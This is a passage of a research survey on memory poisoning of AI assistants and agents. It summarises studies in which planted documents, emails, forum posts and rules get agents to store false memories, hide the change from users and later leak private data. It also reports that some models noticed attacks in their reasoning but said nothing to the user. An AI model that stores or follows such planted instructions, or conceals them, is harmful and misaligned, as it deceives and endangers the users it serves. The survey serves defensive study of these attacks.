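The figures for TrapDoor count malicious packages and their versions, not how many assistants read a planted file or obeyed it. The planted files are also of a kind meant to hold instructions for an assistant, not notes that the assistant took during its work. Cisco, whose researchers demonstrated an attack on the memory files of the coding assistant Claude Code, defines memory poisoning as changing such files to contain an attacker's instructions. That definition applies no matter who changes the files, so devinism and TrapDoor are at least closely related to memory poisoning. Neither case qualifies as memory injection if the term means getting the assistant or its memory manager to store the text.

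### OWASP and MITRE

Two standard catalogues of security threats now include attacks on memory. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Microsoft gives the ATLAS entry as "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory", number AML.T0080.000, and lists it under persistence, the security term for ways an attacker keeps access after getting in. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026. Automation Switch, a website about AI automation, dates that addition to December 2025.

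Both entries' names link memory with context in general, so the entries may also cover planted instruction files like those TrapDoor used. Neither entry measures how often attacks happen.

### How widely attackers use it

Public warnings about memory attacks often rest on invented examples. The security company Forcepoint described a travel page whose hidden text leads an assistant to remember a booking service as the official one and recommend it a month later. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, Forcepoint presented this as a hypothetical scenario.

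David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, thinks attackers do not yet use the technique broadly. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* paraphrases him as saying that researchers are still the main people demonstrating it, which gives organisations time to prepare. He expects attackers to adopt it later as a quiet way of keeping influence over a system.

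His view is compatible with Microsoft's findings because he was talking about attackers, while the companies in Microsoft's study were promoting themselves. Evidence from ClawHub also supports his view, since nearly all the malicious skills that Koi Security found there tried to steal passwords directly. Criminals who can do that have little reason to plant a preference in an assistant's memory and wait for it to take effect.

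Still, the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Kasabji points out that an attack through an ordinary web page or email may leave no malware, stolen login or compromised account for security tools to find. The planted entry might sit unused for weeks, and a user who then gets a slightly biased recommendation has no reason to report it. A better estimate would require searching the memory stores themselves for planted entries. Microsoft's count came from links in email, and the ClawHub studies examined the skills on offer rather than the memories of the agents that had installed them.

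## Experiments with planted instructions in documents and email

In 2026 several groups measured how often memory injection succeeds. They repeatedly gave assistants documents and emails that contained an instruction to save something, and checked the memory store after each attempt. The demonstrations on commercial products and Microsoft's survey don't give a success rate.

### Storing the entry

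In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues published separate rates for how often assistants stored, retrieved and used planted memory entries. They paired each of 700 documents with an entry that an attacker might want an assistant to store. The documents came from 15 public collections and included news articles, court decisions, patents, computer code and company filings.

In 500 of the pairs, the entry was a false statement about the user, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coca-Cola, distrust of official inflation figures or a credit card debt of $47,000. In the other 200, the entry was meant to make an agent do something harmful later. One entry would raise the number of failed logins needed to trigger a security alarm from 5 to 50. The attack text followed the same template in all 700 documents, and the user only asked an ordinary question about the document.

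Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models with two memory designs. In the tool design, the model saved entries itself, as ChatGPT originally did. In the manager design, a memory manager with instructions adapted from Mem0 saved them. The manager saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but never the document, so the attacker's text could reach memory only if the assistant repeated it. A trial counted as a success if a language model judged that the stored entry had the attacker's meaning.

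| Model | False statements, tool | False statements, manager | Agent actions, tool | Agent actions, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

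GPT-5.5 stored 499 of the 500 false statements when it controlled the memory tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored about two thirds of them and very few of the harmful instructions for agents.

When an attack failed, Sonnet 4.6 often told the user that the document contained an instruction to change its memory and that it would not comply. The other models usually answered the question without mentioning the attack. In some cases GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 recognised the attack in their internal reasoning but did not mention it in their replies. A user who gets no warning has no reason to distrust the document or its source.

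A simpler attack, which hid the instruction in a fake user review, produced very different results. With the tool design, GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2% of the false statements and Sonnet 4.6 stored none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 stored about 62% and DeepSeek V4 Pro stored 79%. A test that used only the fake review would have made GPT-5.5 seem well protected.

The rates also depend on the software around the model. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated each company's product, partly from leaked copies of its instructions. In their reconstruction, GPT models receive a document as unlabeled plain text, while Claude receives it inside tags that mark it as a document. GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted entries when they ran it in the Claude or Gemini setup. Sonnet 4.6 still resisted harmful agent instructions in more permissive setups, which suggests that its resistance comes partly from its training.

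Storage rates were lower with the manager because the attack had to get past two models. The size of the reduction depends on the manager. In a smaller test with 70 documents, Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five managers. Across the six assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 as the manager stored the planted entry in 24.3% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stored it in 63.8%. The manager figures in the table come from Flash Lite, the most permissive of the five.

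### Retrieval and use in later sessions

For the later steps, Pulipaka and colleagues chose 400 of the entries and started a new session without the original document. Half of the new requests were on a topic related to the entry and half were not. They tested false statements in conversations with three to six user messages, and they tested agent actions in a simulated OpenClaw workspace with its own task files and memory file.

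The researchers got most of these entries by asking each model directly to save them, rather than from successful attacks, because Sonnet 4.6 had stored too few harmful instructions for a large enough test. They used the wording each model produced or, if it refused, the wording of a model that had agreed. Sonnet 4.6 saved only 56.5% of the agent-action entries even when asked directly, so its later tests included many entries that it had declined to save.

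The table compares GPT-5.5 with Sonnet 4.6. The write rates are for the tool design, and the retrieval rates are for a separate model that selected relevant memories. The use rates count only sessions in which the entry was in the model's context.

| Model and type of entry | Write | Retrieval, related request | Retrieval, unrelated request | Use, related request | Use, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
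| GPT-5.5, false statements | 99.8% | 92% | 6% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, agent actions | 91.5% | 96% | 13% | 79% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.6, false statements | 64.2% | 91% | 6% | 69% | 2% |
| Sonnet 4.6, agent actions | 6.5% | 94% | 14% | 60% | 6% |

A planted entry rarely had any effect unless the user later asked about something related to it.

Some memory systems retrieve entries much less selectively. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a similarity search over stores of 40 to 60 memories. Even when the search returned only the five closest matches, the agent-action entry was among them for 98–99% of unrelated requests. They attribute this to the entry's wording, because an entry about handling files or reports resembles almost any office task. In such a system, the main remaining protection is the model's judgement that the entry does not apply.

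A low rate of storing planted entries did not always come with a low rate of using them. Sonnet 4.6 stored far fewer false statements than GPT-5.5 but used them more often once they were in its context. Entries that directed an agent to send private data elsewhere were among the hardest to plant, yet all six models acted on them more often than on any other type of harmful agent instruction.

Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the high usage rates to the way memory entries blend into the task. An invented illness or debt looks like a constraint that good advice should respect, and a harmful step looks like part of the user's normal workflow. The model can follow the entry and still complete the request. Models may also judge instructions partly by where they appear, which would explain why a model might reject an instruction in a document but accept the same one from memory. The experiment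 did not test this directly.

Human reviewers agreed with the judge model on 97.5% of the agent runs. Agreement was lower but still substantial for conversations, where a memory entry may only slightly influence an answer.

### Success rate of the whole attack

The chance that the whole attack works on a given later request is the product of the three rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieval} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{retrieval})$$

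For GPT-5.5, with a false statement and a related request, the attack's overall success rate is 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 0.50. Most failures occur because the model does not use the entry. For Sonnet 4.6, with an agent action, the rate is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 0.04, mostly because the model does not store the entry.

Multiplying the rates gives an exact result only if the later rates come from entries that passed the earlier steps, and here most came from entries that the models had saved on request. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore also calculated coupled rates, in which only entries planted by the attack went on to the later steps. The coupled rates for related requests ranged across the six models from 41.0% to 73.9% for false statements and from 3.0% to 66.0% for agent actions. The rates for unrelated requests were at most 1% for false statements and 5% for agent actions.

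The results for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 fit these ranges. Multiplying the separate rates for each of the six models gives 39–78% for false statements and 4–79% for agent actions. These products are roughly right at the low end but too high at the top. For GPT-5.4, the product predicts that 79% of attacks on agents succeed, but no model's coupled rate was above 66%.

These figures apply to a single later request. An entry stays in memory and may have many chances to take effect, so the share of planted entries that eventually do could be higher. No one has measured how often real users make a related request.

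The 60–89% in the abstract is a usage rate for agent actions, although Pulipaka and colleagues describe it in the introduction as the rate at which memories are "retrieved". It covers only related requests. When unrelated requests are included, the models acted on 33–53% of the entries in their context.

Pulipaka and colleagues also ran a manual test on the companies' own websites, using only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. The attacks planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. This is good evidence that the laboratory setup resembled the real products. Because the attacks were preselected, the 96% rate for Claude does not show how often attacks on it succeed in general, and it is consistent with the 6.5% rate in the laboratory.

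### One email and a silent agent

An attacker can reach an agent that reads email more easily than one that waits for its user to upload a document, because anyone who knows the address can send it a message. Zhang and colleagues tested this route in July 2026 with WhisperBench, a set of cases run on a real mail server. Each inbox contained ordinary messages and one from the attacker. The agent read them either when the user asked it to check the inbox or when a scheduled task started while the user was away. The user then asked a question in a new session to which the false memory was relevant.

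Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of this in its messages, and behaved differently in the later session because of the memory. Pulipaka and colleagues did not require concealment. In their write test, a reply from Sonnet 4.6 that began with "Memory saved!" still counted as a success.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model, MemGhost, to write the emails. MemGhost received only the false memory to plant and produced a single email, which it could not revise in light of the agent's response. The researchers used 52 cases for training and kept 56 for the test.

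| Model | Stored, scheduled task | Whole attack, scheduled task | Stored, user present | Whole attack, user present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |

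The two headline success rates, both from scheduled tasks, are 87.5% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, the agent stored 54 of the 56 false memories, and 49 of them later changed its behaviour without the user receiving any sign of the change. The abstract attributes the 71.4% to an agent built with the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers, but the results section says all six models ran on OpenClaw.

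The whole attack worked less often when the user was present. For most models, this was largely because the agent described its work in the conversation and revealed the change. MiniMax-M2.5 stored almost every false memory but hid the attack in only 21.4% of cases, because its reasoning appeared in its visible replies. Zhang and colleagues note that training an agent to work quietly and report briefly can make memory injection harder to notice. When the user asked for a list of the agent's actions, the list revealed most of the writes, though the agent often stored the false memory anyway.

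All the entries in WhisperBench are false facts or preferences, so Sonnet 4.6's result here is better compared with the 64.2% of false statements it stored in the experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues than with its 6.5% result for agent actions, where it looked much more resistant. The two results for false information agree fairly well, even though the studies used different agents and attack texts.

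Attacks on the stronger models had to be sophisticated to succeed. Five hand-written attacks, adapted from earlier research on prompt injection, never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. An automated search also failed against Sonnet 4.6 in all 20 cases that Zhang and colleagues tried. On Grok 4.1 Fast, a plain request to save the memory silently was enough in 78.6% of scheduled tasks.

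MemGhost's emails also worked on agents that it had not trained on. With GPT-5.4 and scheduled tasks, the whole attack succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. When the researchers replaced the memory files in OpenClaw and Hermes with Mem0, the rate was 85.7% on both. The attack therefore does not depend on a particular file or storage format.

### How the choice of cases affects the rate

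Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 cases. Before testing any emails, they put each false memory into OpenClaw's memory by hand, with GPT-5.4 as the model, and asked the later question. They kept a case only if the agent then behaved as the attacker wanted. This left 108 cases, and the 56 test cases came from these.

This selection helps researchers study storage and concealment, since an attack using a false memory that never changes behaviour would always fail at the last step. But it also raises the success rate of the whole attack. Of the 54 false memories that GPT-5.4 stored during scheduled tasks, 49 (about 91%) changed its later behaviour. Pulipaka and colleagues, who did not select entries in this way, found that GPT-5.4 used 42% of false statements when the request was related. Other differences between the studies may have contributed to the gap.

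If none of the 92 discarded cases would have worked, the success rate over all 200 would be 0.875 × 108/200, or about 47%. This rough estimate treats the 56 test cases as typical of the 108. It applies only to OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the combination used to select the cases, because a false memory that had no effect on GPT-5.4 might have influenced Sonnet 4.6.

The more relevant figure depends on the attacker. Someone who only wants to do damage can test many false memories on their own copy of OpenClaw and send the ones that work, so 87.5% is the better guide. The maker of Brand X wants one particular preference in memory and cannot replace it with something more effective, so a lower estimate is more appropriate.

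### Differences between agents

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared OpenClaw with Hermes, running both on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases covering six types of attack and seven kinds of task, including web browsing, email and calendar management. They measured how often the agent stored the attacker's content and how often a stored entry influenced a later session on a related topic. The second rate combines retrieval and use.

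On average, Hermes stored the content in 66.67% of cases, and 64.70% of the stored entries influenced the later session. OpenClaw averaged 34.25% and 17.40%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives a success rate for the whole attack of about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw. These averages include attacks with no instruction to save anything, which OpenClaw resisted better on the whole.

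Because the model was the same, the difference must come mostly from the design of the agents. Hermes saves information more readily and adds its memory to the model's instructions at the start of every session. Dash and colleagues describe OpenClaw as retrieving stored entries only when the agent searches for them. But OpenClaw also normally loads some memory files at the start of a session, and an entry planted in one of those would have more influence than one in the daily notes. Zhang and colleagues also make this distinction.

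Two attacks on OpenClaw show why a storage rate alone can mislead. An explicit instruction to remember something created a memory entry in 18.25% of cases. An instruction that took effect only after an ordinary "yes" from the user, much like Rehberger's delayed attack on Gemini, did so in 67.89%. But 44.23% of the entries from the explicit instruction influenced a later session, compared with 13.79% from the delayed one. The two attacks were therefore almost equally effective overall, creating an entry that influenced a later session in about 8% and 9% of cases.

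OpenClaw's low rates may partly reflect the test conditions. In the email, Slack and web page cases, Dash and colleagues put the attacker's text directly into the context, with a label and an instruction to treat it as untrusted outside data. A deployed agent would fetch the text through its tools and might not get such a clear warning. Dash and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their use of a single model.

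### Rules that leak data

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, studied standing instructions that make an agent leak private information. The user gave an agent a file containing a quiz question and asked for the answer. The file also contained an instruction to remember a rule, such as adding the attacker's account to every new calendar event. In a later session, the user gave the agent a task the rule covered.

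The researchers combined 30 quiz questions with four rules, one each for email, calendars, shared documents and online forms. They saved each combination as plain text, a PDF and an image, making 360 files. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code with two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Max. Since Claude Code was not running a Claude model, the results do not show how Claude would respond.

OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7% of attempts, and the rule leaked data in 55.5% of the later sessions. For Claude Code, the figures were 66.9% and 81.7%. Huang and colleagues define the second rate for rules already in memory, so it appears to exclude failed attempts to store the rule. If so, the whole attack worked in roughly 41% of cases on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code.

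The file format strongly affected how often the agents stored the rule. OpenClaw stored it from 99.4% of the plain-text files, 67.2% of the PDFs and 54.5% of the images, and the order was the same for Claude Code. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text enters the context directly, while the agent has to open a PDF or image with a tool and is then more likely to treat the content as untrusted. They did not test this explanation separately.

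Claude Code was more likely to leak data in a later session than in the session in which it read the file. With Qwen3-Max, the leak rate was 6.4% in the same session and 70.0% in the later one. This may be because the agent trusts a rule in its own memory more than the same rule in a file. OpenClaw's leak rate, however, was higher in the later session with only one of the three models and lower with the other two.

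On OpenClaw, the calendar rule leaked data in 87.8% of later sessions and the email rule in 37.8%. Each rule had only one later request to trigger it, so the difference could come from the wording of the two requests rather than the type of task.

### Why results for the same agent vary so much

Three of the studies ran whole attacks on OpenClaw, with very different results.

| Study | Model | Stored | Whole attack |
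|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 34% | About 5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Max | 74% | About 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues, user present | GPT-5.4 | 95% | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, scheduled task | GPT-5.4 | 96% | 87.5% |

Zhang and colleagues got the highest rates even though only they required the attack to stay hidden. But they used a specially trained attack and had removed the false memories that did not work on GPT-5.4. Dash and colleagues included attacks without instructions and, in many cases, labelled the attacker's text as untrusted. The groups also used different models, and none ran another group's attack on the same version of OpenClaw with the same model, so the published figures do not show how much each difference affected the rates.

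Pulipaka et al. and Zhang et al. both tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with weak and strong attacks. When GPT-5.4 controlled its own memory, it stored few or no entries from the weak attacks and more than 90% from the strongest in both studies. Sonnet 4.6 stored none from the weak attacks and 52–73% of the false statements from the strongest. A low storage rate in a single experiment may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a well-protected agent.

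## Experiments with false information and no instructions

In the experiments with documents and email, the attacker's text usually told the assistant to save something. Other studies test false claims that come without such an instruction. These studies are the closest counterpart to the misinformation effect, in which misleading information that people encounter after an event changes what they later report about it.

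### False claims read in the background

OpenClaw runs scheduled checks of inboxes, feeds and other sources, called heartbeats. By default, they run in the same session as the user's conversation. The chat window does not show what the agent reads during a heartbeat, and if the agent decides that nothing needs attention, the software also hides its reply. A stranger's post can therefore be in the agent's context when the user next asks a question, even though the user never saw it.

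In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (March 2026), which predates the WhisperBench experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tracked false claims from this kind of reading into memory and later answers. They built MissClaw, an isolated copy of Moltbook, a discussion site whose members are mostly AI agents. Five OpenClaw agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities, browsed MissClaw during heartbeats.

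The researchers wrote nine false or misleading posts, none of which asked the agent to remember anything. Three recommended a version of a real software package that has a known security flaw, three recommended the riskier of two invented financial products, and three cited academic papers that do not exist.

In the simplest test, the user asked a related question in the same session, straight after the heartbeat. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, agents with five different personalities gave the misleading answer in 47% of cases on average. The "bold" agent had the highest rate, at 61%, and the sceptical agent's rate was 17%. The bold agent's settings encouraged it to take risks and dismiss warnings, so its rate is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

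Agreement among the commenters mattered more than the author's rank. The rate fell sharply when at least one comment expressed doubt, even if a moderator had written the post. A post from an ordinary account with unanimous support still misled the agents often. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily fake agreement by opening several accounts. However, a doubting comment also gives the agent a reason to be careful. Testing a post with no comments would have helped to show whether the agents were responding to agreement or to the warning.

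To test long-term memory, the researchers gave the agent unrelated tasks, asked it to save its notes, and ended the session. They then asked the question in a new session. The table shows the results without web search, first for an agent sent to read a single false post and then for an agent that browsed 20 posts, one of them false.

| The user's request before the session ended | Stored, single post | Later answer misled, single post | Stored, 1 post in 20 | Later answer misled, 1 post in 20 |
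|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings in MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per row, one for each pairing of a personality with a post. If so, the agent stored the false information in 41 of 45 runs, and the information influenced a later session in 34 of 45. Both of these headline results come from runs with the most explicit request to save, in which the agent had read only the false post and its comments.

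Although the attacker gave no instructions, the user asked the agents to save the information. When the user did not ask, the agents stored none of the claims and gave no misleading answers in the new session. This also indicates that they would not have made the same mistakes without the claims in memory. The result may not hold for systems that save without being asked, such as ChatGPT's current memory.

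Mixing the false post with true ones reduced storage under the strongest request from 91% to 29%, and influence on later answers from 76% to 18%. Posts about the financial products were the most successful, with 60% stored and 33% affecting a later answer. The longer feed also made OpenClaw more likely to trim old material from the context, so the experiment does not separate the effect of competing posts from the effect of trimming.

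Web search helped more in new sessions than in the original one. In the original session, it lowered the average rate of misleading answers only from 47% to 44%. In a new session after the strongest request, it lowered the rate for the single post from 76% to 42%. The agents decided whether to search, and some relied on the post even after searching.

The experiments used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. In February a developer proposed a fix that removes uneventful heartbeats from the session's record. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shared session would remain a risk, but they did not test a later version or a model other than Haiku 4.5. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current OpenClaw agent would store such a post.

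### A true statement stored under the wrong person

An agent can store a false memory after reading a post that contains nothing false. Suppose an agent posts that its owner likes a certain weather service, and quotes the conversation in which the owner said so. The site labels the post with the publishing agent's name. Another agent reads the post and stores "the user prefers this weather service" as a fact about its own user.

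Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, a study from October, call this error role grounding misattribution. In their notation, a preference is a pair $(v, r)$, where $v$ is its content and $r$ is the label of the speaker, such as "user". The agent has to work out which person the label refers to. If $\omega(a)$ is the person whom agent $a$ serves, then in the agent's own conversations

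$$\rho^{a}(\text{user}) = \omega(a)$$

where $\rho^{a}$ is agent $a$'s rule for matching labels to people. In a conversation quoted from another agent, $a^*$, the same word refers to $\omega(a^*)$, the other agent's user. The error occurs when the memory system applies its usual rule to the quotation and stores $(v, \omega(a))$ in place of $(v, \omega(a^*))$.

The post contains no claim about the user of the agent that reads it, even if an attacker invented the quoted conversation. The false statement first appears when the system writes the entry to its memory store, so fact-checking the post would not reveal the problem.

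Bu and colleagues tested five memory systems, including Mem0, with six models. Agents browsed a simulated social site that included an attacker's post, and later had to choose a tool for each of 500 requests, such as looking up the weather or finding a job. They chose the tool from the attacker's post in 92.4% of cases on average. Without the post, one model choosing from ten tools picked no tool for more than 32% of the requests in any category.

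The researchers then examined how three of the systems had recorded the preference. Hindsight attributed it to the wrong user, without mentioning the publisher, in 99% of entries, Mem0 in 78% and A-MEM in 76%. An agent using A-MEM chose the attacker's tool in 96% of cases when it retrieved an entry that attributed the preference to its own user, but in 9% when the entry correctly named the other party. Choosing at random among ten tools would give about the same rate as the latter. This is unusually direct evidence that the attribution, rather than mere exposure to the tool's name, caused the behaviour.

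Recording who published a post does not prevent the mistake. Every post kept its publisher's name throughout the experiment, but the name identifies the author, and the memory system still has to work out whose preference the author is describing. The researchers also asked the systems to label each entry, as they wrote it, as belonging to "my owner" or "other". Mem0 labelled 92% of the entries "my owner", and the other two systems gave all of them that label. The systems had misread the posts, not just worded the entries carelessly.

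The form of the post matters a great deal. Mem0 attributed 95% of entries correctly when the publisher reported its owner's preference without quoting the conversation. But reposted notes and some other documents that included the owner's preference also steered the agents, so a post can steer them without quoting a chat.

In a further test, the post also contained a preference for more accurate results, and the attacker's tool requested private data as a way to improve accuracy. The agents handed over the data in 69.6% of cases on average. The rates were 18% to 66% for the two GPT-5.6 models and 68% to 97% for the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

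Memory entries can also leave out the conditions attached to a statement. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. Of the 599 notes the agents then wrote for themselves, 93% were broader than the instruction, and such notes led agents to skip important checks in later tasks. The experiment involved no attacker and no outside text, so part of the danger comes from the ordinary process of condensing a conversation into a note.

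### False facts and existing knowledge

Training gives models a good deal of information about subjects such as software, geography and science, which might protect them against false entries on those subjects. Sakib and Das (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*. They built an agent that answers multiple-choice questions using a memory store. They gave it false information in earlier conversations, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and later asked the related question in its normal form. The study therefore deals more with the effect of false entries than with how an outsider gets them stored.

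The effect was weak overall. Sakib and Das report 82 changed answers out of 1,064, or slightly under 8%, though their separate rates for each model add up to 83. The total is consistent with asking four models 266 questions each. The next table shows each model's share of changed answers and its accuracy before the false information, on the question collection whose size fits that total.

| Model | Machine learning: correct before | Changed | Cybersecurity: correct before | Changed | Networking: correct before | Changed |
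|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99.1% | 0.9% | 98.3% | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 0.9% | 96.6% | 1.7% | 99.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 95.5% | 4.5% | 87.9% | 8.6% | 90.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi3-14B | 94.5% | 17.3% | 60.3% | 34.5% | 83.7% | 18.4% |

Phi3-14B, an older open model, accounts for more than two thirds of the changes. GPT-5.4 mini changed a single answer.

More accurate models changed fewer answers, which is consistent with knowledge protecting them. But knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because Phi3-14B changed nearly four times as many answers as Gemma2-9B even though the two were almost equally accurate on machine learning. Phi3-14B may be more easily influenced by whatever is in its context. A better test would compare the questions a model answers reliably with those the same model answers by guessing. The measure also counts wrong answers that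 became right as changes.

The heartbeat experiment is less reassuring about whether a model's knowledge protects it. Public security advisories list the flaws in the recommended software versions, whereas the financial products were invented, so nobody could have known about them. If knowledge gave strong protection, the software posts should have misled the agent much less often than the financial posts. Under the strongest request to save, the software posts misled it in 80% of later sessions, and the financial posts in 73%. Under the next strongest request, the figures were 13% and 60%, so the pattern is unstable. A model may also know a great deal about a package without remembering which minor version has a flaw.

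This kind of protection is least likely for facts about the user. A model's training provides no information about whether a particular person prefers Pepsi or owes $47,000, two of the statements that Pulipaka and colleagues planted. An invented preference also contradicts nothing unless the user has said otherwise.

### Word lists and altered notes

Psychologists can produce false memories with just a list of related words. People who study words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" often remember "sleep", though it was not on the list. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 this test with 120 words from eight such lists. The model then had to indicate whether each word in a test series had appeared among them.

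GPT-4.1 recognised every word it had studied. It also accepted 11.4% of the related words that had been left off the lists, compared with 5.3% of other words that were not on them. Cao and colleagues regard this as a parallel with human false memory, but the resemblance is faint, since people accept the omitted related words about as often as the words they studied. Two small open models, from the Llama and Mistral families, rejected all the omitted related words.

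In *Can an LLM dream?* (November 2026), Zou found no such errors in an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent kept its memory as text and rewrote it each night from a transcript of the day's conversations. After ten simulated days, Zou slipped word lists into an ordinary conversation and tested the agent that evening and again after the next night's rewrite. It never claimed to have seen a word missing from the lists.

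The designs differ in whether the list is still available during the test. GPT-4.1 had the whole list in its context and had to judge each word against it. A related word can then seem familiar because the model associates it so strongly with the listed words. After the nightly rewrite, Zou's agent had only its notes, and Zou's explanation for the result is that the agent cannot read back a word that is not in them.

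That explanation does not account for the evening test, when the agent presumably still had the day's transcript. The choice of model and lists may matter as much. Zou wrote new lists after finding that Opus 5.5 could name the missing words from the classic lists, which Cao and colleagues had used. Nobody has given both tests to the same model with the same lists, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

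The agent that resisted the word lists was vulnerable to plausible errors in its source material. Zou was testing a theory that dreams help the brain by replaying the day in distorted form, rather than simulating an attack. Before each nightly rewrite, Zou corrupted between 5% and 40% of the messages in the transcript. In one set of runs, the changes were plausible: a different name, number or place, or a message from an earlier day. In another, Zou replaced or interrupted the messages with passages and words from *Moby-Dick*.

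The agent could answer 76% of questions about its conversations when the transcripts were intact. With plausible changes to 40% of messages, this fell to 60%. The same amount of text from *Moby-Dick* made no difference, because the agent recognised it as out of place and left it out of its memory. In the one run Zou checked, the memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted and no text from the novel. A comparable run with plausible changes had one such note.

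The most relevant result is that the agent often used a wrong detail when the correct one was still in the transcript. For questions whose answers appeared in several messages, Zou changed some of those messages and left at least one intact. The agent answered 40% of these questions correctly after plausible changes, compared with 75% when nothing was corrupted and 79% after random text was inserted.

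Zou compares this with the misinformation effect. The comparison fits these questions best because the agent had both the true and the false version to draw on. If every message containing the answer had been changed, the agent had only a false record and could hardly have done better. The questions were about personal details, so the model again had no outside knowledge to check against.

Changes to 5% of messages had no measurable effect on overall recall, and the drop at 20% was within the variation between runs. An attacker who wants to replace a single fact needs to affect only the passages about that fact, which may be less than 40% of a transcript. But Zou tested one model on three conversation histories and scattered the changes at random, so the study doesn't show how often a targeted attack would succeed.

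### Telling its own words from those it was given

An agent can also lose track of whether it produced a piece of information itself. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell internally generated information from externally supplied information. It is a form of source monitoring. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested this ability in six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families (*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, July 2026).

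For some word pairs, the models received both words and had to copy the second. For others, they had to generate the second word themselves. They were then asked where the second word had come from. When this question followed immediately, every model correctly identified all the words it had generated, which was easy because it had only just produced them.

In a harder version, the models first completed 10 or 20 pairs and then answered the questions about sources in the same conversation. Without feedback on their answers, they correctly identified 76% of the words they had been given but only 38% of their own. Guessing would produce 50%. Most models could barely tell the two sources apart and tended to answer that a word had been given to them. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was the clear exception.

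Telling the models after each answer whether it was right closed the gap but left average accuracy at about 57% for both kinds of word. The smaller Gemma 3 model began to give systematically reversed answers. In the delayed test, the models were about as confident when wrong as when right.

These models are smaller or older than the ones behind leading assistants, and a single word offers few clues to its origin. Still, the results suggest that developers shouldn't rely on a model to reconstruct the source of an entry. The most common error was mistaking a word the model had produced for one it had been given, which could lead an agent to attribute its own guess to the user. The opposite error, which would lead an agent to treat outside information as its own work, was less common, at about 24% of the given words in the delayed test without feedback.

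## False records of the agent's own past work

Some agents save finished tasks and use them as worked examples. EHRAgent, a research agent that answers questions about electronic health records, works this way. When a clinician asks, for example, how long a patient last spent in intensive care, the agent writes a short program that finds the answer in the hospital's database. It then saves the question, its reasoning and the program. When a similar question arrives, the agent copies the saved record into its context and tends to follow the same pattern.

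Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe the general design. For a new request $q$, the agent finds the $k$ most similar past requests and gives the model

$$(q_1, s_1), \ldots, (q_k, s_k), q$$

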